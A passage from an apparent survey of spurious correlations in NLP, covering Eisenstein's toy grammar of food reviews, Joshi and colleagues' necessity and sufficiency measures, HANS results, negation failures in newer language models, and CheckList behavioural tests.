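| Positive | Negated copula, negative adjective | $1-\beta_+$ | wasn't disappointing |
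| Negative | Plain copula, negative adjective | $\beta_-$ | was disappointing |
| Negative | Negated copula, positive adjective | $1-\beta_-$ | wasn't delicious |

The parameter $\alpha$, which lies between −1 and 1, determines how strongly pizza goes with praise and sushi with complaint. The parameters $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the shares of positive and negative sentences that contain no negation. For example, if $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta_+ = 0.95$, a sentence like *the pizza wasn't disappointing* has probability 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175, not counting the choice of particular words. Each sentiment has probability 1/2 for all parameter values.

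### An informative word that has no effect

From the table, the probability of a positive sentiment given that the subject is pizza is

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{(1+\alpha)/4}{(1+\alpha)/4 + (1-\alpha)/4} = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$ this is 0.70, so the subject violates UIF. But if someone replaced every subject with *the pizza*, the copulas and adjectives would stay as they were, and half of the sentences would still be positive. In the notation for interventions, $P(\text{positive} \mid do(X_1 := \text{the pizza}))$ is 0.5. The label is counterfactually invariant to the subject, and the subject is nevertheless informative. (Veitch and colleagues required invariance of a model's predictions. Here it is a property of the correct label.)

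The confounding also works in the other direction. If $\beta_+ = 0.95$ and $\beta_- = 0.80$, a positive adjective raises the probability that the sentence is about pizza from 0.50 to 0.63, even though changing the adjective cannot turn a sentence about sushi into one about pizza. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the label being predicted. The subject, for example, is legitimate evidence for the target but not for the sentiment.

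Real reviews contain similar correlations. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) fitted a probabilistic grammar to IMDb film reviews, then searched it for patterns associated with one label. One symbol in the grammar mostly produced names. A group of names that included Steven Seagal appeared in 174 training reviews, 95.5% of them negative, and a group that included James Stewart appeared in 751, 88.6% of them positive. The search selected these names because their labels were skewed, so the figures do not describe actors in general. Eisenstein holds that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the actors' identities, though not independent of them.

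### Correlations without annotator bias

The copula and the adjective do affect the sentiment. Because the two sentiments are equally common, their probabilities cancel, and

$$P(\text{negative} \mid \text{negated copula}) = \frac{1-\beta_-}{(1-\beta_+) + (1-\beta_-)},$$

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{positive adjective}) = \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + (1-\beta_-)}.$$

Suppose people use negation in 5% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones, so that $\beta_+ = 0.95$ and $\beta_- = 0.80$. The formulas then give 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 and 0.95/1.15, or about 0.83. With 100 occurrences, the expected z-statistic for the negated copula would be 6, enough to count as an artifact at the threshold used for SNLI. Under the rejection-sampling model, the 0.80 would come from an annotator who discards three quarters of the positive sentences with a negated copula. The grammar produces the same 0.80 without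 discarding any sentences, because people who dislike a dish are more likely to say it wasn't good than people who like it are to say it wasn't bad.

Eisenstein objects that Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to bias and priming in annotators. This is a little unfair, since they also list the word frequencies of existing texts as a source of bias. But the example shows that "bias" is a misleading name for some of what the z-test detects.

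The next table shows what it takes to remove the correlations.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta_+$ | $\beta_-$ | P(positive given pizza) | P(negative given negated copula) | P(positive given positive adjective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

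Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the confounding between dish and sentiment but does not affect the other two correlations. The copula is uninformative only if $\beta_+ = \beta_-$, meaning that negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences. The adjective is uninformative only if $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$. Both equations hold only if $\beta_+ = \beta_- = 1/2$.

In the last row, no part of the sentence carries any information about the sentiment by itself, so UIF holds. Yet changing *delicious* to *disappointing* flips the sentiment of every sentence, and so does changing *was* to *wasn't*. UIF therefore does not imply invariance, and the earlier example of the subject shows that the converse fails too. Eisenstein considers the disagreement unsurprising in theory, because one can check UIF by counting, while invariance depends on a causal model.

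### How exact the balance has to be

For the adjective to be uninformative, half of all uses of *delicious* must come after a negation, but nobody writes like this. Eisenstein observes that the conditions become less plausible from the subject to the copula to the adjective, and that larger grammars add more conditions, so full UIF becomes "vanishingly rare". The grammar that Friedman and colleagues learned has a vocabulary of up to 20,000 words and 96 symbols that stand for words or phrases, compared with nine such symbols in the toy grammar. The toy grammar also gives all positive adjectives the same rate of negation. In English, *wasn't bad* is common and *wasn't atrocious* is rare, so the balance would have to hold for each adjective separately.

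Eisenstein counts conditions but doesn't estimate how far typical text is from meeting them, and a slight imbalance might be harmless. Still, the number of words the z-test flagged in SNLI agrees with his expectation.

### "Not" and "delicious"

Many researchers would like a definition that treats the correlation between negation and the label as suspect, but not the one between *delicious* and the label, because *delicious* expresses approval by itself while *not* reverses the sentiment of whatever follows it. Neither UIF nor invariance distinguishes the two words. Both violate UIF in ordinary text, both can satisfy it in a balanced dataset, and changing either can change the sentiment.

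A dataset builder could balance only negation by sampling sentences until $\beta_+ = \beta_-$. Sampling until $\beta_+ = 1 - \beta_-$ would instead balance the adjectives, and the two definitions give no reason to prefer either choice. Eisenstein suggests that a reason might come from considering many tasks at once and preferring each feature to inform only a few labels directly. *Delicious* would then be a reasonable cue for opinions about food, while *not* would be an implausible direct cue for negative sentiment, contradiction and every other label it accompanies.

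### Domain knowledge

Eisenstein's main conclusion is that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the language and the task. Because almost every word is informative, identifying the harmful correlations requires a causal model as well as statistics. He does not expect anyone to write a complete causal model of language, but for many tasks people can state part of one, such as that the cast of a film does not determine whether a review is favorable.

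Eisenstein therefore proposes focusing on features that are informative in the data but that, under a plausible causal model, could be changed without changing the label. In the grammar with $\alpha = 0.4$, the subject is a spurious cue for sentiment by this criterion, but the adjective and the copula are not. The z-test can identify candidate features, but a person has to judge whether changing them would change the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey Eisenstein co-wrote, distinguishes two kinds of test that such judgments make possible: invariance tests, such as swapping the dish, and sensitivity tests, such as adding a negation.

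The proposal rests partly on Eisenstein's claim that frequencies vary from one kind of text to another, while facts such as the meaning of *delicious* are mostly stable. If a second city prefers sushi and has $\alpha = -0.4$, a classifier that uses only the subject falls from 70% accuracy to 30%. But $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are also frequencies. If $\beta_-$ drops from 0.80 to 0.30 because writers in the new setting prefer polite understatement, a classifier that uses only the adjective falls from 87.5% to 62.5%. A classifier that combines copula and adjective correctly is right every time in both settings. Relying on a causally relevant word alone is therefore also fragile. Eisenstein accepts this as a motivation for UIF and writes that a predictor that depends on negation being rare has not achieved competence.

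### What a toy grammar can show

The grammar is simple, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that one condition implies another. Its simplicity does limit what the result implies for real text. The sentiment is invariant to the subject only because Eisenstein assumed it. In English, *the pizza was cold* is a complaint, but *the sushi was cold* usually isn't. When the subject can change what an adjective implies, the advice to remove correlations with the subject is less clear and takes more domain knowledge to apply.

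Gardner and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Eisenstein thanks two of them, Gardner and Noah Smith, for feedback, so they probably knew the argument. Their distinction between sorting reviews and testing understanding suggests a defence. If UIF is a requirement for tests, it need not be common in ordinary text, just as the conditions of a controlled experiment need not be common in nature.

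The grammar supports this defence. Suppose a tester removes the confounding by setting $\alpha$ to 0 and leaves the other parameters at 0.95 and 0.80. A classifier that looks only at the adjective, ignoring negation, still scores 87.5%. With both parameters at 0.5, it scores 50%, while a classifier that handles negation scores 100%. The fully balanced test is clearly better for finding out whether a model understands negation, but Eisenstein's proposal on its own would not lead anyone to build that test.

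The defence does not cover Gardner and colleagues' further claim that their assumption reasonably describes complex language understanding problems, and the grammar is a good argument against that claim. Treating UIF as a demand on tests also still requires domain knowledge, because someone must decide which features to balance. Eisenstein points out that the candidates range from bytes to whole sentences, and that a single word can express more in some languages than in others. The Turkish word *beğenmedim*, for example, means "I didn't like it" and includes the negation. Requiring it to be uninformative about sentiment would make little sense, because the composition that the test is supposed to measure happens inside the word.

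### Later uses of the distinction

Some later papers, such as *CASCADE Your Datasets for Cross-Mode Knowledge Retrieval of Language Models* (2025), cite Eisenstein only for the general warning that spurious correlations threaten the reliability of language systems. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) go further than his conclusion about domain knowledge, arguing that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what a developer or user intends the model to do.

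Combining statistics with causal judgments has proved more useful in practice. *UNMASK*, for example, checks whether a classifier relies on a cue before turning to edited examples. *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers* (2023) estimates a feature's average causal effect on the label from the training data, so that a classifier can keep real effects and drop confounded ones. In the balanced grammar, such an average can hide a feature's effect. Switching from a negative to a positive adjective makes the sentiment positive after *was* and negative after *wasn't*. If half the copulas are negated, the average effect is zero, even though every switch flips the label.

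Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, adopt the term UIF and Eisenstein's finding that neither condition implies the other. They argue that neither condition is the right requirement for a word like "not", which is necessary but not sufficient for predicting the label.

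## Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi and colleagues observe that researchers had called two different kinds of feature spurious. Some features are irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore them. For example, replacing the director's name in *Spielberg's new film is brilliant* leaves the review positive. Other features are necessary to determine the label but not sufficient. Given the premise *The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time* and the hypothesis *The differential will not grow*, a reader who can't see the word "not" can't determine the label, so a model has to use the negation together with the rest of the pair. Joshi and colleagues argue that many of the features studied as spurious, including negation words and lexical overlap, are of this second kind.

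In their causal model, the words of a text have a common cause, such as the reviewer, and any word may also affect the label. A word can therefore correlate with the label because of biased data collection, as when a search engine returns positive reviews of famous films, or because the word itself changes the label. Negation in NLI correlates with the label for both reasons, since it changes what a hypothesis means and crowd workers used it as a shortcut for writing contradictions.

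### Two probabilities

The definitions come from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Let $X$ be a feature, $c$ the rest of the text (the context), and $Y_x$ the label the text would have if someone set the feature to the value $x$. The probability of necessity (PN) of $x$ for the label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PN}(x, y \mid c) = P\big(Y_{x'} \neq y \mid x,\, y,\, c\big),$$

where $x'$ is a random alternative to $x$ that fits the context, such as *Ip Man* for *Titanic*. In words, PN is the probability that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if someone replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns the opposite change:

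$$\mathrm{PS}(x, y \mid c) = P\big(Y_x = y \mid x',\, y',\, c\big),$$

where $y'$ is any label other than $y$. This is the probability that putting the feature into a text that lacks it, and has another label, would produce the label $y$.

Both depend on the context. If the premise is *The woman was happy* and the hypothesis is *The woman angrily remarked "This will not work!"*, the label is contradiction with or without "not", so PN is low. In *This movie was on a similar level as Titanic*, on the other hand, the film's title can decide the sentiment. To get one figure per feature, Joshi and colleagues average over contexts:

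$$\mathrm{PN}(x, y) = \sum_c \mathrm{PN}(x, y \mid c)\; P(c \mid x, y).$$

If replacing "not" changed the label of 80 out of 100 contradictions that contain it, PN would be 0.8. PS is averaged over texts that lack the feature and have a different label.

They define the spuriousness of a feature as $1 - \mathrm{PS}$ and call the feature spurious if this is greater than zero. The definition doesn't use PN, but PN separates the spurious features a model should ignore from those it needs.

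| Feature | Label | PN | PS | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name | Positive | Low | Low | Spurious and irrelevant |
| "Not" | Contradiction | High | Low | Spurious but necessary |
| High lexical overlap | Entailment | High | Low | Spurious but necessary |
| "The movie is brilliant" | Positive | Varies with the rest of the review | High | Not spurious in practice |

### Estimating PN for lexical overlap

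For a director's name, domain knowledge is enough to put both probabilities near zero. They are harder to estimate for lexical overlap, and Joshi and colleagues work through an example. The premise *The doctor was paid by the actor* entails the hypothesis *The actor paid the doctor*, whose words all occur in the premise. Each row below replaces one word of the hypothesis with a word not in the premise.

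| Altered hypothesis | New label |
|---|---|
| The teacher paid the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard | Neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor | Entailment |

The label changes in three of the four cases, so PN would be 0.75 for this pair if the four replacements were equally likely. Joshi and colleagues conclude that overlap has high PN, because a random replacement is rarely a synonym. Overlap isn't sufficient, though, since many pairs with high overlap are not entailments.

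This conclusion depends heavily on how one samples the replacements. Lowering the overlap between two sentences requires changing words, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the overlap from the effect of the new word's meaning. If every replacement were a synonym, the overlap would fall just as far, but PN would be close to zero.

Joshi and colleagues also ran a small version of the experiment, in which RoBERTa filled in the replacements and they labelled the results themselves. On 20 randomly chosen examples, they estimated a PN of 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap and 0 for added punctuation. If there were 20 examples for each feature, a 95% interval for negation would run from about 0.58 to 0.92. The figures therefore distinguish negation from punctuation but not from overlap. The procedure required only that the new word differ from the old one, so it could have replaced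 "not" with "never". They give no estimate of PS, although PS alone determines whether a feature is spurious. They list the labour such estimates require as a limitation, because a person has to check every altered example.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, show how much PN can depend on the replacement. They had language models score prompts for risk, changed one risky passage at a time, and counted how often the score changed. For the passage a model had named as most influential, PN was 0.706 when the replacement contrasted with the original and 0.311 when it expressed the same kind of risk in other words.

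### Problems with the definition

Taken strictly, the definition makes nearly every feature spurious, because PS is 1 only if the feature produces the label in every context. Even *the movie is brilliant* fails if the reviewer is quoting someone else's opinion to mock it. Joshi and colleagues admit this and suggest that in practice a feature with high PS can count as non-spurious, but they don't say how high it must be.

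The definition errs in the other direction for some features. Joshi and colleagues built an artificial task whose inputs are sequences of ten numbers. The label is 1 if the first two numbers are identical or the sequence contains a 2, but not both. They give the presence of a 2 as an example of a necessary spurious feature. But if a sequence has label 0 and contains no 2, its first two numbers must differ, so adding a 2 always changes the label to 1. PS for label 1 is therefore 1, and the feature isn't spurious for that label by their own definition.

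In Eisenstein's grammar of food reviews, "not" has a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1 for negative sentiment, because negating the copula in a positive sentence with a plain copula, such as *the pizza was delicious*, always makes the sentence negative. This is true even in the balanced version of the grammar, where half of the sentences with a negated copula are positive, such as *the pizza wasn't disappointing*. A classifier that answers "negative" whenever it sees "not" would get that half wrong. PS doesn't count these errors because it covers only texts that don't yet have the label, and *the pizza was disappointing* is already negative.

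In NLI, the neutral label lowers PS. Suppose that negating an entailed hypothesis always produces a contradiction and negating a neutral one leaves it neutral. If entailed and neutral hypotheses are equally common, the PS of "not" for contradiction is 0.5.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) uses the same names, PS and PN, for simpler quantities. Its PS is the share of inputs with the feature that a model gives the label, and its PN is the share of inputs given that label that have the feature. If a model labels every sentence in the balanced grammar correctly, "not" has a PS of 0.5, which fits the intuition that the word alone doesn't determine the sentiment. But this PS is an ordinary conditional probability, so it can't distinguish a word that affects the label from one that only occurs alongside it.

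PN and PS don't measure whether a feature correlates with the label in a dataset. Joshi and colleagues write that if both are zero, every label is equally likely given the feature, but this is true only when there is no confounding and the labels are equally common. In Eisenstein's grammar, the subject *the pizza* has a PN and PS of zero for sentiment, yet 70% of the sentences about pizza are positive when $\alpha = 0.4$.

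### Testing models on a necessary feature

Despite these problems with PS, the distinction between irrelevant and necessary features matters for testing. One can test whether a sentiment classifier relies on directors' names by swapping the names and checking whether its predictions change. The same test would be wrong for "not", because deleting the word often should change the prediction. Relying on "not" is a fault only if the model ignores the words that "not" combines with. A model may ignore them because "not" was confounded with the label in its training data, or because it never learned a construction such as double negation.

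Testing for this fault requires keeping "not" in place and changing the label through the context, for example by replacing "good" with "bad". HANS, a challenge set from McCoy and colleagues, does the same for lexical overlap. All its pairs have complete overlap, and half are entailments. But any change to the context introduces new features, and a model may fail because it can't handle them. Joshi and colleagues therefore compared HANS with pairs from the MultiNLI development data in which more than 80% of the words in the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent for two models trained on MultiNLI.

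| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

BERT seems to rely on overlap almost completely on HANS, but much less on the MultiNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive in *The senators were helped by the managers* and the adverb in *Probably the artists saw the authors*. They advise caution in judging the size of the problem from a challenge set.

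Unfamiliar constructions can't be the whole explanation. A model that couldn't interpret the passive and had no bias toward either label would also make many errors on the entailed pairs, where both models score over 99%. More likely, the models answer "entailment" by default when overlap is high, unless the sentence contains something they have learned to treat as an exception. The MultiNLI pairs may also make the models look better than they are, because these pairs come from the same source as the training data and other artifacts can help. For example, a contradiction that repeats most of the premise may contain an added "not".

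### Balancing the data and removing the feature

An irrelevant feature is independent of the label if nothing confounds the two, and a balanced dataset reproduces this independence. A necessary feature affects the label, so balancing has no independence to restore. Joshi and colleagues suggest that balancing instead helps with necessary features by giving more weight to rare combinations, such as positive reviews with a negation. A model may then learn these combinations better, but it still needs different knowledge for texts with and without the feature.

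To test this, they prepared two versions of the MultiNLI training data. In one, they added "!!" to the end of some hypotheses, which doesn't change the correct label. In the other, they separated pairs with more than 80% overlap from pairs with less than 20%. They made all labels equally common in each group, trained RoBERTa-large on one group, and tested it on both. Accuracy was about the same on both groups when they differed in punctuation, but varied widely when they differed in overlap. Models trained on high-overlap pairs did especially badly on low-overlap entailments. Many high-overlap entailments require only knowledge of word meanings, for example that *the whole week* means *the entire week*. Low-overlap entailments more often require knowledge of the world, for example that someone in the northern part of Canada lives in a cold place.

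The comparison isn't quite fair, because adding punctuation with a program leaves the two groups otherwise alike, while pairs with high and low overlap differ in many ways. An irrelevant feature that occurs naturally, such as film genre, might also give unequal results, since people describe horror films and romantic comedies with different words. A model trained on both overlap groups together might also do better than one trained on only one.

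Another approach removes the feature from the model's internal representation of a text. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the feature in the representation, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can find the feature. After about 300 rounds, overlap was much harder to detect, and accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment had dropped sharply. Removing punctuation had little effect on accuracy. When negation was removed, accuracy held up much longer but then also fell suddenly.

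This agrees with the view that a necessary feature is part of larger units, so that deleting "not" from the representation also deletes "not good". But the representation has only 1,024 dimensions, and 300 rounds can remove much other information. The punctuation result only partly controls for this, because overlap was harder to remove.

The same view may explain why Mendelson and Belinkov found in 2021 that a spurious feature can be easier to extract from a model after debiasing. If the model has learned what "not good" means, a simple classifier can detect "not" in its representation. In the artificial task with sequences of numbers, the 2 stayed easy to extract even when it was independent of the label. In a version where the 2 had no effect on the label, it became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened.

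Joshi and colleagues then measured how extractable features were in RoBERTa-large after training it on MultiNLI in several ways. Subsampling discards examples until the feature and the label are independent. Product of experts and debiased focal loss (DFL) reduce the influence of examples that a deliberately biased model already gets right. Group-DRO trains the model to improve its results on the group where it does worst. The table shows compression, where higher values mean that a linear classifier can extract the feature more easily.

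| Training method | Lexical overlap | Negation | Added punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| DFL | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group-DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

None of the methods made overlap or negation harder to extract. Joshi and colleagues also state that punctuation becomes harder to extract after debiasing. It became clearly harder to extract with subsampling and Group-DRO and slightly harder with product of experts, but easier with DFL, where extractability rose from 47.6 to 48.5. Even after subsampling balanced the data, a linear classifier could detect this irrelevant feature with 97.7% accuracy.

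### Later uses of PN and PS

*Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023) applies the distinction to questions about pictures. A person in the picture is irrelevant to the question "How many trees are in the picture?", while the words "Is the man" at the start of a question are necessary but don't determine the answer. The paper measures sufficiency by how certain a model's predictions are when the feature is present. This measure doesn't require counterfactual labels, but it describes the model rather than the task. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) computes PN and PS for individual numbers in a classifier's last layer instead of for words, and derives a lower bound on the probability that such a number is both necessary and sufficient.

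*Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) points out that PN and PS can't be estimated from observational data unless the feature is monotonic, meaning that it never pushes the label in opposite directions. With that assumption, PN is

$$\frac{P(Y = y) - P(Y = y \mid do(X := x'))}{P(X = x,\, Y = y)},$$

where $x'$ is the alternative to $x$. Negation violates the assumption. In the balanced version of Eisenstein's grammar, its opposite effects cancel out, so the formula gives it a PN of 0, when the true value is 1.

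Other papers use the probabilities of necessity (PN) and sufficiency (PS) to test whether language models can reason about causes. In *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024), GPT-3.5-turbo answered direct questions almost perfectly but had an error rate above 25% on the corresponding counterfactual questions. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) counts errors about necessity and sufficiency case by case, because comparing overall distributions of PN and PS doesn't show whether the individual judgements are right.

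Pawar and colleagues use the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) to check models' explanations of their own decisions. They asked eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families to match clients with financial advisors and to name the three client features that mattered most. In 57.6% of the answers, a feature the model left out had a higher PN than at least one of the three it named. The outcome is the model's own decision, so the method needs no human labelling, but it also can't show whether a feature is necessary for the right decision.

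### Lexical overlap in newer models

Like Schwartz and Stanovsky, Joshi and colleagues placed some hope in prompting large language models, which have also seen many constructions in pretraining. Results on HANS partly support this. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) found that BERT-base, trained on MultiNLI, scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o, prompted without examples, scored 82%. Even if all its errors were on pairs without entailment, it would have labelled 64% of those correctly.

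Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, gave models eight solved SNLI examples in the prompt. On HANS, GPT-4o scored 88.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 86.9%, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 81.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 73.1%. When the prompt also showed the models how to argue for every possible label before choosing one, Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose to 85.4%, while GPT-4o's hardly improved. Model size still matters, since the one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 52.3%, close to chance, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

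A higher score on HANS doesn't always mean better understanding. When Min and colleagues added graphs of each sentence's meaning to GPT-4o's prompt, the model's accuracy rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The graphs exaggerated small differences between the sentences, so the model answered "non-entailment" more often, which happened to raise its score on HANS.

Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI still mistake word overlap for entailment. In *UNMASK*, BERT-base correctly classified 9.5% of the non-entailed pairs in the lexical-overlap part of HANS, and 54.3% after debiasing, with large differences between training runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MultiNLI, and its method also improved HANS scores mainly on non-entailed pairs. *On the Persistent Effects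 of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that embedding models, which turn texts into vectors so their meanings can be compared, also struggle when two sentences share most of their words but differ in an attribute or a relation.

New datasets can still contain the word-overlap cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, reports results for guessing labels from word overlap alone. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) was 57.0% on the unfiltered data, 54.1% on the normal test set and 39.7% on the hard one.

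### Negation in newer models

Progress on overlap has not fully carried over to negation. On NAN, a challenge set for negation in NLI, the models that Honda and Oka tested scored between 64.7% and 76.0% with ordinary solved examples in the prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy on sentences with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether a prefix or the word "not" expressed the negation. It also cites a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

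In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested current models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They built 105,048 examples from six existing benchmarks, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" as the negation, and checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous. They then counted how often a model changed its answer under negation, considering only questions it had answered correctly without the negation. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The six open models ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1-8B to 62.6% for Gemma 3-27B. When a model changed its answer, the new one was nearly always of the right type, such as another city.

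People rarely ask such questions, so these rates are weak evidence of how often negation causes errors in ordinary use. The failure differs from that of the early NLI models, which treated "not" as sufficient for contradiction. A model that answers "Madrid" with or without "not" ignores a necessary feature, and it gets the negated question wrong because its answer is invariant to the negation.

Yoon and colleagues traced the failure inside several open models. Negation weakens the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". If the model is very confident in the original answer, the weakening may not be enough to stop the model from repeating it. The models repeated the original answer more often as their confidence in it rose, and also when it was itself the favoured answer.

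Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, also found suppression in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but they consider another mechanism more prominent, in which the models build a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. Joshi and colleagues had attributed errors with necessary features to models failing to learn how those features combine with their context. But in the models Zhou and colleagues studied, some components process negation correctly, while attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts that lead to wrong answers. Switching off those attention modules greatly improved accuracy on questions with negation.

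## CheckList and HateCheck: tests sorted by ability

A developer can't tell from a single score on a negation benchmark whether a model ignores "not", gives it too much weight, or goes wrong only when it comes late in the sentence. Test suites sorted by ability separate these faults because each ability has its own examples and failure rate.

Test suites of this kind date back at least to the mid-1990s, when the European project TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing) compiled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in English, French and German and sorted them by grammatical phenomenon. FraCaS, another European project of those years, produced 346 inference problems sorted by topic, such as plurals, quantifiers and comparatives. Each suite served one purpose, and experts had to write every item by hand.

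Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* as a method and software tool for writing such tests for any language task. They took the idea from behavioural testing in software engineering, where a tester compares a program's inputs and outputs without looking at its code. CheckList therefore also works on commercial systems whose training data and structure are secret.

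### The grid

A tester who uses CheckList fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, meaning abilities to test separately. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten: vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms, antonyms and categories), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events in time, negation, coreference (what a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. They offer the list as a starting point and expect testers to add to it. The columns are three types of test:

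- A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple examples with known labels. For example, a sentiment model should classify *The food is not poor* as positive or neutral.
- An invariance test (INV) changes something that should not matter, and the prediction should stay the same. In a tweet to an airline, the tester might replace "San Jose" with "Denver".
- A directional expectation test (DIR) makes a change whose effect is predictable. Adding *You are lame* to the end of a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

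An MFT needs a correct label for every example. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that most INV and DIR tests need no labels, because they check the relation between two outputs and not whether either is correct. Testers can therefore run them on any unlabelled text. However, a model that calls every tweet positive passes every invariance test.

Testers write templates to produce many examples with little effort. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" comes with a list of words for each slot, and the tool generates every combination. Five negations, eight verbs and ten nouns would give 400 sentences. The tool can also use a language model, RoBERTa, to suggest words for a slot. RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret" for the gap in *I really ___ the flight*, and the tester sorts these by sentiment. Google's commercial sentiment model failed on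 76.4% of sentences from the negation template.

### Failures in sentiment analysis

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment models, along with BERT and RoBERTa trained on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. BERT and RoBERTa were 92.7% and 94.8% accurate on that dataset. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Capability and type | Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
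|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, MFT | That cabin crew is extraordinary | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Vocabulary, DIR | Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Named entities, INV | Change a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Time, MFT | I used to hate this airline, although now I like it | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| Negation, MFT | The food is not poor | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
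| Negation, MFT | I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negation, MFT | This aircraft is not private | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

The commercial models did worse than the two research models on most tests that did not require a neutral answer, although the commercial models were advertised for social media and the research models were trained on film reviews. An ordinary test set can also hide problems with negation. BERT and RoBERTa correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the SST-2 sentences with a negation, but a real review with a negation usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, which the template leaves out.

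### Failures in duplicate detection

In the second task, a model decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. BERT and RoBERTa were right on about 91% of the ordinary examples, above the estimated human accuracy. Here are some of their failure rates on minimum functionality tests.

| Capability | Pair of questions | Same meaning? | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | How can I become a biased person? / … a person who is not biased? | No | 18.6 | 0.0 |
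| Negation | How can I become a positive person? / … a person who is not negative? | Yes | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Time | Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / … before 10pm? | No | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| Semantic roles | Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Yes | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| Semantic roles | Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | No | 97.4 | 100.0 |

A model that answers "different" whenever only one of the questions contains "not" passes the test in the first row and fails the one in the second. RoBERTa came close to this pattern, so its perfect result in the first row is not enough to show that it has mastered negation.

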